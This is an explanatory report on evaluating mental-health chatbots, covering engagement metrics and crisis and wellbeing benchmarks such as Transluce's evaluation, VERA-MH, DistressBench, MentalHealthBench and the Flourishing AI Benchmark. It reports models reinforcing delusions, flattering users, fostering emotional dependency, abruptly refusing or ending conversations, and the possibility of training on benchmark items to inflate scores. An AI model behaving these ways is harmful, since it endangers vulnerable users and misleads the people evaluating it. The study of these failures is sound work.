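A developer could ignore ratings and count how often people act on a chatbot's advice, but that is not a reliable sign of benefit either. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues report that these people's well-being did not improve as a result. Even if the advice was harmless, a company that measured success by how often people followed it would have overstated its benefit.

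Akbulut and colleagues ran a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice daily for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had details from a questionnaire about the user, while others had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on personalization. So when regular users rate a chatbot highly, part of the reason may be that they have become used to it. A developer that compares this month's ratings with last month's could mistake growing familiarity for an improvement in the product.

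Emotional dependence is a further concern, because a dependent user will look like a loyal and satisfied one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomized trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, measured dependence directly, along with loneliness, problematic use and time spent with other people. It compared different ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but Ruan and colleagues point out that every group used one. The trial can therefore show whether one kind of chatbot leaves people lonelier or more dependent than another, but not whether they would have been less lonely without any chatbot.

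### Do people who use a mental health chatbot more improve more?

Companies have financial reasons to increase use of their products. Anderson and colleagues mention usage-based pricing and customer retention targets, and Ruan and colleagues add advertising, which has begun to appear in AI assistants. A company whose chatbot is built for mental health could argue that more use means more treatment, but studies of three such products have produced conflicting results.

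In one study of Woebot, the people who used it least improved most. In *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Hoffman, Flom and colleagues (2023) sorted 202 adults into three groups by how much they used Woebot, how they rated their working relationship with it and how much they applied its suggestions in daily life. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm.

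| Group | Use of Woebot | Applied its suggestions to a large or very large extent | PHQ-8 at start | Change after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Efficient engagers" (63) | Lowest | 71% | 10.3 | −5.3 |
| "Early utilizers" (58) | High at first, then falling | 50% | 9.4 | −4.0 |
| "Typical utilizers" (81) | Middling | 44% | 8.7 | −2.4 |

The groups' levels of use overlapped so much that the differences could be due to chance, so the results don't show that using Woebot less is better. The efficient engagers differed from the other groups in that they agreed with Woebot on goals and put its suggestions into practice. They also started with the highest depression scores, so they had more room to improve. That does not fully explain the result, because their scores fell by about half while those of the typical users fell by just over a quarter. But they were more resilient from the start, and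 there was no control group to show how they would have done without Woebot.

Ash shows the opposite pattern. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that depression improved by d = 0.54 among the heaviest users, compared with 0.13 among people who dropped out early. These figures cover 23,813 users and are based on PHQ-9 scores predicted by a model, not users' own answers. The gradient was similar among the 298 people who filled in the real questionnaire. As in Ash's pilot study, these effects compare people with their own earlier scores.

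A second study of Ash found a much weaker link. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues followed 1,284 new users for four weeks in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026). Three of the four authors worked for Ash's maker. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a 0-to-10 scale, and satisfaction with relationships, sleep and days spent outside the home also improved a little. Each extra day of use was associated with a life satisfaction score only 0.027 points higher at week four, or about a quarter of a point for ten extra days. The number of messages people sent did not predict any of these outcomes.

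This study also asked users how far they agreed that they had special abilities that others lack, to check for one possible effect of flattery. Their answers did not change. That is mildly reassuring, although a single question could easily miss an inflated self-image. More companies could ask a similar question.

The third product, the Mental app, is marketed mainly to men. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, 2026) examined how 112 users spaced their sessions. People who had long sessions in occasional bursts had the lowest average depression score on the PHQ-8, at 3.5, and people who had short sessions at steady intervals had the highest, at 10.6. A product team that tracks regular use would consider the more depressed group its better customers.

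McAlister surveyed these people only once, so it is unclear whether steady use kept them depressed or depression made them return. The differences between the groups also mostly disappeared when McAlister included people with as few as two sessions, rather than only those with at least five.

### Why these correlations can mislead in either direction

Heavy use of a chatbot can be correlated with good results even if the chatbot doesn't help. As with Ash's pilot study, people may keep using an app because they already feel better. Hopeful people may also both use an app more and recover faster. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active Ash users with registered but inactive users. The active users reported better mental and physical health and fewer problems at work, but the researchers warn that this does not show that Ash caused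 the difference. People who sign up for an app but don't use it may well be having a harder time in general.

Heavy use can also coincide with bad results even when a chatbot helps, because people in distress seek support more often, as the loneliest students in the Kai trial did. People who recover may stop using the chatbot because they no longer need it.

Suppose a useless chatbot has 200 users, and 100 of them recover on their own within two months.

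| | Recovered, among heavy users | Recovered, among light users |
|---|---|---|
| If 70 of the recovered and 30 of the others are heavy users | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| If 30 of the recovered and 70 of the others are heavy users | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The chatbot seems to work better the more people use it in the first case and seems to do harm in the second, but its true effect is zero in both.

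Missing data adds to the problem, because Van Swearingen and colleagues counted only people who filled in the questionnaire at week four. The median person in that group had used Ash on 19 of 28 days, for about 39 hours in total, though the app may have been open but idle for some of that time. In the larger study by Wolfe and colleagues, 52% of Ash users were early dropouts. People who disliked Ash and left in the first week would hardly appear in the smaller study, whatever happened to them afterwards.

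Researchers can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning something that changes how much people use an app, such as reminders. If people who get reminders use the app on three more days and score 0.6 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people who don't, each extra day lowers the score by about 0.2 points. This assumes that reminders help only by increasing use, which may not be true, since a friendly message can cheer someone up even if she never opens the app.

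### The case for tracking use

The best argument for tracking engagement is that people have to use a tool to benefit from it. Dropout is a serious problem for mental health apps. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of popular apps in which only 4% of the median app's users opened it on a given day. They also cite a review of digital programs in which between 0.5% and 28.6% of users finished the program or were still using it after six weeks.

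Chatbots built on language models can lose people just as quickly. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied Clare, a chatbot that people can phone or text. Of 348 people who actively used it in 2023 and 2024, 53 (15%) were still using it and filled in the questionnaire at four weeks, and 21 (6%) did so at eight. Some of the others may have kept talking to Clare but skipped the questionnaires, though use also fell after the first week. In the Woebot study, by contrast, 58% of participants opened the app in the eighth week, perhaps partly because the researchers paid them up to $100.

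A company with Clare's figures has good reason to find out why people leave. If most users quit before the first useful exercise, the quality of that exercise hardly matters. Engagement data is also cheap to collect, available immediately, and covers people who never fill in a questionnaire. A sudden change in one person's use, such as several hours of chat every night, could be an early sign of trouble.

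But this argument supports getting people far enough to benefit, not rewarding every additional minute. Some people leave because the chatbot has helped them, and Hoffman and colleagues warn against calling them dropouts. A company can't distinguish them from people who gave up in disappointment using usage logs alone, because both groups stop opening the app. It would have to contact former users some weeks later and ask how they are doing.

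## OpenAI's crisis measures and the Transluce evaluation

OpenAI's safety tests already covered suicide when it released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025. That October, it published far more detailed figures on users in crisis and on how well ChatGPT responds to them. Independent tests in 2026 found that newer models almost never encourage suicide. They also found that models often handle ambiguous situations badly and leave out some of the help clinicians want them to give.

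### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of warning sign are in a given week:

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
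| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small shares represent many people. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If the rate has stayed the same, the number would be at least 1.5 million people.

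The true share of suicidal users could be higher or lower than 0.15%. That figure leaves out anyone who hides their intentions or only hints at them. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists and other doctors, note that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. But some people who seem to be planning suicide are not. OpenAI warns that because these signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. Without a comparison group, the figures also can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone more or less suicidal.

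### How OpenAI defined and graded a good reply

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. If a user says he would rather talk to an AI than to people, for example, the model should be friendly but encourage him to keep up his other relationships. If a user believes someone is inserting thoughts into her head, the model should take her fear seriously without confirming the belief. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers.

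The company used these guides both to train an October 2025 update to GPT-5 and to measure the results. It checked the update in three ways:

| Area | Automated tests: compliant replies, August → October version of GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Real conversations: estimated fall in noncompliant replies since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
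| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 42% | About 80% |

A reply rated "compliant" may be harmless without being much help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives nearly identical scores for psychosis and emotional reliance under the name "not_unsafe". For that metric, a language model checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies forbid.

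The rise from 27% to 92% also exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the August version was bound to score badly. An updated model would probably score higher on those cases even if it were little better overall. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with an older model.

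Two of these clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% if each had called half the replies desirable at random. A score of 92% therefore means that the model followed OpenAI's written standard closely, but experts might have judged a fair number of those replies differently.

### ChatGPT's safeguards in 2026

Along with the October update, ChatGPT began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, offering crisis hotlines more widely and suggesting breaks during long sessions. Long conversations had been a known weakness. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of 40-turn conversations about self-harm in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations went on, while the October version was more consistent.

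Warning signs can also appear in separate conversations. On Monday a man might write that he feels hopeless, and on Wednesday he might make a request that looks ordinary without that context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for such cases. ChatGPT keeps these short notes about earlier warning signs for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern.

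In tests that spread the warning signs across conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Related updates improved safe replies by 50% in long single conversations on the same subjects. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. OpenAI also tested whether the summaries made everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

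Some safeguards depend on people outside the conversation. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found parents were not alerted as intended. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) says the nonprofit Common Sense Media found the same month that the teen version had failed in five key areas. A test that scores only the model's replies would not show whether a warning reached a parent.

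### Transluce's independent evaluation

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a much broader test on August 31, 2026. It covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. A language model played 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed as difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviors.

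More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviors. Half have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are less clear-cut behaviors that the team identified during the project. Transluce checked the judges against human labels. To make the simulated users more realistic, it used anonymized patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which the developers supplied under formal agreements.

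The newer models handled obvious crises much better than the older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania less often, in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A user's risk could still depend heavily on which recent model she used. These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, so real users would probably see such replies less often.

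Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because they were no longer available in consumer apps. Extra safeguards in the apps might have changed the models' behavior, which limits the comparison with older models. But when Transluce tested models that were still available in both settings, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

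Recent models did worse when the danger was less obvious. They often treated a worrying request as an ordinary writing task, even when earlier details suggested that the user was writing about her own suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly urged users to seek support while supplying troubling material in the same reply. Older models were more likely to supply such material without expressing concern. A test that checked only for a hotline number would pass a reply that contained both, so judges need to score the help and the harm separately.

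Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes a similar pattern in a test by the company Mpathic. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Models generally handled explicit risk well but struggled with subtler signs. They did worse on eating disorders, which users may present as discipline or fitness. Leading AI developers pay Mpathic for advice on their models, so it is not fully independent of them.

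### VERA-MH: one question at a time

VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, recommend simulating two conversations with each of 100 users, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. A judge model then rates each conversation in five areas:

- detecting possible risk
- asking directly about it
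- guiding the user to human care
- holding a supportive conversation
- respecting the limits of an AI

The judge works through up to 35 short questions, starting with the most serious faults in each area. When it finds a fault, it records the rating and moves to the next area. A model gets "best practice" in an area only if the judge finds no fault there. Developers can see which fault caused a poor rating, but the judge may not check for less serious faults in that area.

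*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports a test of an earlier version in which clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The short questions probably helped, since Belli and colleagues found that they made both human and automated ratings more consistent. However, the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so a judge may be accurately scoring conversations that real people would never have.

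Belli and colleagues applied the newer version to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report 20 figures for each model instead of one total, which makes the models harder to rank. Spring Health says that commercial models vary meaningfully in how they detect and respond to risk. The software is public and an evaluation costs about $220, so outside researchers can afford to repeat it. But a developer can also train a model on the same 100 simulated users, which could raise its ratings without making it respond as well to anyone else.

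### DistressBench and the missing steps

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found larger shortcomings than Transluce's results on obvious crises might suggest. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they revised and extended a model's draft checklist of what a good reply should contain, giving more important items more points. On a simplified checklist with items worth 20, 12 and 8 points, a reply containing only the first two would score 32 out of 40, or 80%.

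Across 25 models, the median score was 71.4% and the best was 88.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at taking useful steps:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model in that area |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give useful resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
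| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Even when a model met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, it missed at least one step toward help 35.3% of the time. For example, it might suggest "talking to someone" without naming the crisis service that the clinician had specified. In a random sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier reply.

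The tests differ mainly in what they count as a good reply:

| Test | User's side of the conversation | What the graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated tests | Cases chosen to be difficult for its models | Content that its policies forbid |
| Transluce | 157 simulated users in crisis | 14 helpful and harmful behaviors, each scored separately |
| VERA-MH | 100 simulated users, ten of them without suicide risk | The most serious fault in each of five areas |
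| DistressBench | Fixed messages written by clinicians | Every item on a checklist for that conversation |

A kind but vague reply can do well on a test for harmful content and still lose many points on DistressBench. Rein and colleagues scored only the last reply in each conversation. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in their sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. They count this as a failure, though the user could have scrolled up to find it. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. A test that rewards refusals would count these empty replies as safe, but DistressBench gives them a zero.

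Checklists favor long replies, which have more chances to include each item. The top-scoring model typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and fell from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. A person in acute distress may not be able to read that much. VERA-MH handles this better because it lowers a chatbot's score for presenting resources in an overwhelming way. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that their total score matches clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

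The models seem capable of including the missing steps. When the researchers paired a model's reply with one that included a step it had left out, the model usually chose its own. But it could usually identify the reply with the missing step when it was given the clinicians' criterion. Developers could probably train models to include these steps, but they would first have to decide whether the clinicians' standard is the right one.

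### Why most alarms would be false

Signs of suicidal planning are so rare among ChatGPT users that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not at risk. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are at risk, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90% of the people at risk and 1% of everyone else. It would therefore flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

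| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are at risk. Users who are not at risk are so much more numerous that 1% of them is more people than 90% of those who are. Counting flags would also put the share of users at risk at 1.13%, more than seven times the true share.

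Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and make 57% of the flags correct. But if developers do this by making the detector stricter about what it flags, it will probably miss more than 150 of the people at risk.

A second check can help. If the chatbot asks each flagged user directly about suicidal thoughts, and the answers correctly identify 90% of those at risk and 90% of those who are not, 1,215 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms remain. That makes 55% of the remaining flags correct, but the second check misses another 135 people at risk. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, when someone who hides her intentions from one may hide them from the other.

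The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A gentle question or a phone number at the end of a useful reply does little harm. Ending the conversation, alerting a parent or calling emergency services can do a great deal, especially if it teaches a person not to mention sad thoughts again. With 900 million users, the detector in the example would flag about 10 million people a week. At two minutes per person, human review of their messages would take around 9,700 reviewers working 35 hours a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

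Crisis tests show little about false alarms, because nearly all their simulated users are in trouble. VERA-MH is partly an exception, since it counts a false alarm as a minor fault and includes ten users with no suicide risk. Each of the ten has two conversations, so there are 20 chances for a false alarm. A model that wrongly raised suicide in 5% of such conversations would still have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of making no mistakes in all 20. Among the million users in the example, the same rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

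### What happens after a hotline referral

Some laws now require AI counselors to refer people in crisis to help, and many tests give models credit for doing so. A referral helps only if the person follows it, and neither of OpenAI's posts on crisis safeguards reports what share of users do.

NPR reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT for months and died by suicide in February 2025. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a human trained to assess their risk. One case cannot show how well referrals work in general, but it shows that a chatbot can give the recommended hotline number while no one who could help learns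 of the danger.

The research on referral is mostly indirect. According to Morrin and colleagues, callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, and a sudden disconnection can interrupt that improvement. Studies of psychotherapy also link an early or imposed ending to worse results, although people may leave therapy because they are already doing badly. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. They acknowledge that this evidence does not prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

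The alternative is to give the referral and keep talking. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to continue. This could help the user feel supported until human help is available. It could also lead them to delay calling for help, and an AI can do little to keep them safe in the meantime. Sentio calls for more research comparing the two approaches.

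Researchers could study this directly by randomly assigning consenting users with mild distress to receive either a hotline number alone or a number with an offer to help plan the call. They could then ask each person whether they had contacted anyone, how distressed they felt the next day and whether they had felt turned away. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments of this general kind. The results of such a trial might not hold for people in immediate danger, who would be much harder to study ethically.

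### Slow deterioration

Crisis measures give developers a minimum standard to check models against before each release. Developers can also test old and new models with the same simulated users, as Transluce did to show that newer models reinforce delusions less. But these tests work best when the danger is visible in a fairly short conversation.

Some people get worse over days or weeks, sometimes through hundreds of messages. Morrin and colleagues describe users who talk with a chatbot compulsively, sleep less and withdraw from other people, although no single reply looks unsafe. Suppose a woman talks to an AI counselor until two every morning about a quarrel with her sister. A judge who read any one of those conversations might find nothing wrong, but after a month she is exhausted and has stopped calling her friends.

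Longer tests can catch some of this. Alongside DistressBench, Rein and colleagues released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, behave badly. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20. Sycophancy was the most common, appearing in 15 conversations, and emotional dependency appeared in 10. Because the testers were trying to provoke violations, these rates do not show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

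Even a full transcript doesn't show what happens after the user closes the app, and two people can write the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to keep chatting. They also suggest tracking sleep and behavior afterwards. With users' consent, researchers could link donated transcripts to health records and look for hospital admissions, self-harm or changes in medication.

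### People who are not in crisis

OpenAI's figures for the share of weekly users showing each of the three signs add up to 0.37%, but the true total is lower because some people show more than one. At least 99.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users therefore show none of the three signs. Many of them use it only for work or homework, but others talk about loneliness, a divorce or a job they hate.

For users who show no sign of suicide risk, a crisis test can show little more than whether the model raises a false alarm. Omar, for example, might have almost no symptoms of depression but rarely feel cheerful or energetic. If he talked to a chatbot about his life, it could flatter him, bore him or help him reconnect with an old friend. In each case, VERA-MH's judge would mark all five areas "not relevant", as long as he showed no sign of suicide risk and the chatbot raised no false alarm.

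## MentalHealthBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark: scoring conversations outside emergencies

Some newer benchmarks also cover conversations with people who are not in crisis. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench checks replies against criteria that clinicians helped write, and the Flourishing AI Benchmark scores how well a model's answers support seven parts of a good life. Both grade what a model writes without following real people afterwards.

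### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench on September 23, 2026. The company argued that most earlier tests had focused on emergencies because of their importance to safety, and had measured success by broad criteria fixed in advance. This left it unclear how models handle other conversations, such as those about a difficult relationship, everyday stress or a loved one who needs support. OpenAI believes these conversations require accuracy, practical judgment and respect for people's right to make their own decisions.

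More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build the benchmark. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, says they came from 22 countries and gives these figures:

- 1,215 synthetic conversations, meaning invented ones rather than real users' chats
- 19 languages
- three levels of risk: non-acute, high-risk and emergency
- four types of user, including teenagers, adults and caregivers
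- 5,262 weighted criteria for grading replies

That is about four criteria per conversation if no two conversations share a criterion. If the conversations were divided evenly among languages, risk levels and types of user, each combination would have about five conversations. The benchmark could support a claim about everyday conversations in general, but hardly one about how a model treats caregivers who write in a particular language about a high-risk situation.

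### How a weighted rubric produces a score

A weighted rubric is a points checklist like the ones in DistressBench. In the version below, faults lose points as well.

Suppose Nadia has been caring for her father since his stroke. Her brother lives an hour away and rarely visits. She asks an AI counselor whether wanting her weekends back makes her a bad daughter. Reply A tells her that anyone would be worn out, recommends a day center for her father and urges her to stop speaking to her brother. Reply B also recognizes how tired she is. It asks whether her brother or anyone else could take some weekends, and leaves it to her to decide what to ask of them. With an invented rubric, the two replies might score like this:

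| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes her exhaustion without judging her | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks who else could share the care | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Suggests a practical form of relief | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaves the decision to her | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Urges her to cut off her brother | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 3 | 16 |
| Score | | 14% | 73% |

Without the penalty, Reply A would have scored 50%. So the result depends a good deal on how serious the clinicians think it is to take Nadia's side against her brother.

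The score also depends on how strictly the grader reads each criterion. If Reply B had asked only "Is there anyone who can support you?", one grader might count that as asking who could share the care, while another might think it was about emotional support. Reply B would score 73% if the criterion were met, 57% with half credit and 41% with none. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with adolescents, ten clinicians rated 30 conversations in two practice rounds meant to make their ratings more consistent. They still found it hard to tell a partly met criterion from a missed one.

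### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

A rubric for Nadia's conversation lists what clinicians think a good reply to her should contain, while the Flourishing AI Benchmark scores every answer against a general theory of a good life. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) takes six dimensions from VanderWeele's work on flourishing and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality. Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches and ministries, directed the research.

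The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Some have a right answer, and many of these come from existing exams. The rest require the model to give advice in its own words. Hilliard and colleagues say more than 75% of the questions have a right answer, but their itemized list adds up to about 69%. They tested 28 models, and OpenAI's o3 came first.

| Dimension | Source of the questions with a right answer | o3's score | Average score |
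|---|---|---|---|
| Character and virtue | Moral scenarios | 87 | 58 |
| Close social relationships | Sociology questions, a practice exam for family therapists | 79 | 67 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | A research paper on activities that help people flourish | 68 | 65 |
| Meaning and purpose | Academic philosophy | 66 | 56 |
| Mental and physical health | Anatomy, medicine and nutrition | 83 | 72 |
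| Financial and material stability | Personal finance quizzes | 88 | 81 |
| Faith and spirituality | World religions | 43 | 35 |

Language models grade the written advice, in these steps:

1. A judge model takes on the role of an expert in the question's dimension, such as a financial professional.
2. It works through a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is something the user can act on.
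3. Software adds up the weighted answers. The best possible total is 32.5, and a reply that promotes harmful behavior loses 100 points. Totals below zero become zero, and the rest are rescaled to 100, so a total of 26 becomes 80.
4. Judges for the other dimensions also score the reply if they consider it relevant to theirs. If advice about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family, for example, the relationships judge scores it too.

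Each dimension therefore has three scores: one for right answers, one for advice on its own questions and one for advice on other dimensions' questions.

A reply that does not answer the question, or only refers the user elsewhere, scores zero, the same as a harmful one, which discourages unhelpful caution. But Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not assess whether a model defers to a human expert when it should, as an AI counselor sometimes must.

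### Why the benchmark uses a geometric mean

An ordinary average would let a model make up for terrible advice about relationships with excellent advice about money. To prevent this, Hilliard and colleagues use the geometric mean. For seven dimensions, that means multiplying the scores together and taking the seventh root:

overall score = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

They combine the three scores within each dimension in the same way, using the cube root. Three invented models show the effect:

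| | Six dimensions | Seventh dimension | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 70 each | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uneven model | 80 each | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| Model that fails one dimension completely | 80 each | 0 | 69 | 0 |

With a geometric mean, adding the same number of points also raises the overall result more on a low score than on a high one. Doubling any one score raises the overall result by about 10%, so a developer would gain as much by raising the weakest dimension from 10 to 20 as by raising a middling one from 40 to 80.

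Using a geometric mean made little difference to o3's overall score, which was 72 compared with an ordinary average of 73, because even the worst of its seven scores was well above zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. These results date from July 2025, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. Hilliard and colleagues set the target at 90, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

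### Objections to the choice of dimensions

Faith and spirituality is the most disputable of the seven dimensions. VanderWeele considered religious community, like family, work and education, a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. That correlation fits VanderWeele's view at least as well as theirs. Hilliard and colleagues also cite evidence that more educated people report greater well-being, so by the same reasoning education could be a dimension too.

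Their better argument is that many religious people consider communion with God part of flourishing. A benchmark that ignored this would score advice to those users inaccurately. But an atheist who asks about a career change may be better off with a reply that doesn't mention God, and one fixed standard cannot suit both users.

All 28 models scored lowest on faith, and o3 lost more points for its advice than for gaps in its knowledge. It answered 74% of the questions about world religions correctly, but the judges gave its advice on faith questions 43 out of 100. They gave its advice on other subjects only 25 when they considered it relevant to faith. Leaving out faith would raise o3's overall score from 72 to 78 and keep the top three models in the same order, so there would still be no model that reached 90.

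The exam questions are a bigger problem for anyone using the benchmark to choose an AI counselor. The table compares o3's average scores across the seven dimensions with those of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta that came last.

| | o3 | Llama 3.2 1B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right answer | 79 | 25 | 54 |
| Advice on each dimension's own questions | 74 | 68 | 6 |

The best and worst models scored far apart on exams but almost the same on advice. On health questions, the judges gave the small model's advice 88 and o3's 92, although the small model got only 23% of the factual health questions right. Small models may give decent general advice, but the judges may also have been too lenient or unable to recognize bad advice that sounded sensible. Either way, the overall ranking mostly reflects knowledge of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy, which matters less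 to someone like Nadia than the quality of the advice.

### A larger flourishing test

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, score simulated conversations on 809 behaviors, some beneficial and some harmful. They score the two kinds separately so that a model's good behavior does not offset its bad behavior. Ten models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful, so a test that counted only helpful behavior would understate their differences.

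The models did worst at supporting users' own learning and skills, showing desirable behaviors 45.9% of the time and avoiding undesirable ones only 16.3% of the time. An AI counselor with this weakness might write a user's difficult message to a friend instead of helping her work out what she wants to say. She might be grateful but no better prepared for the next quarrel.

### MindEval and EMPATH: scoring longer conversations

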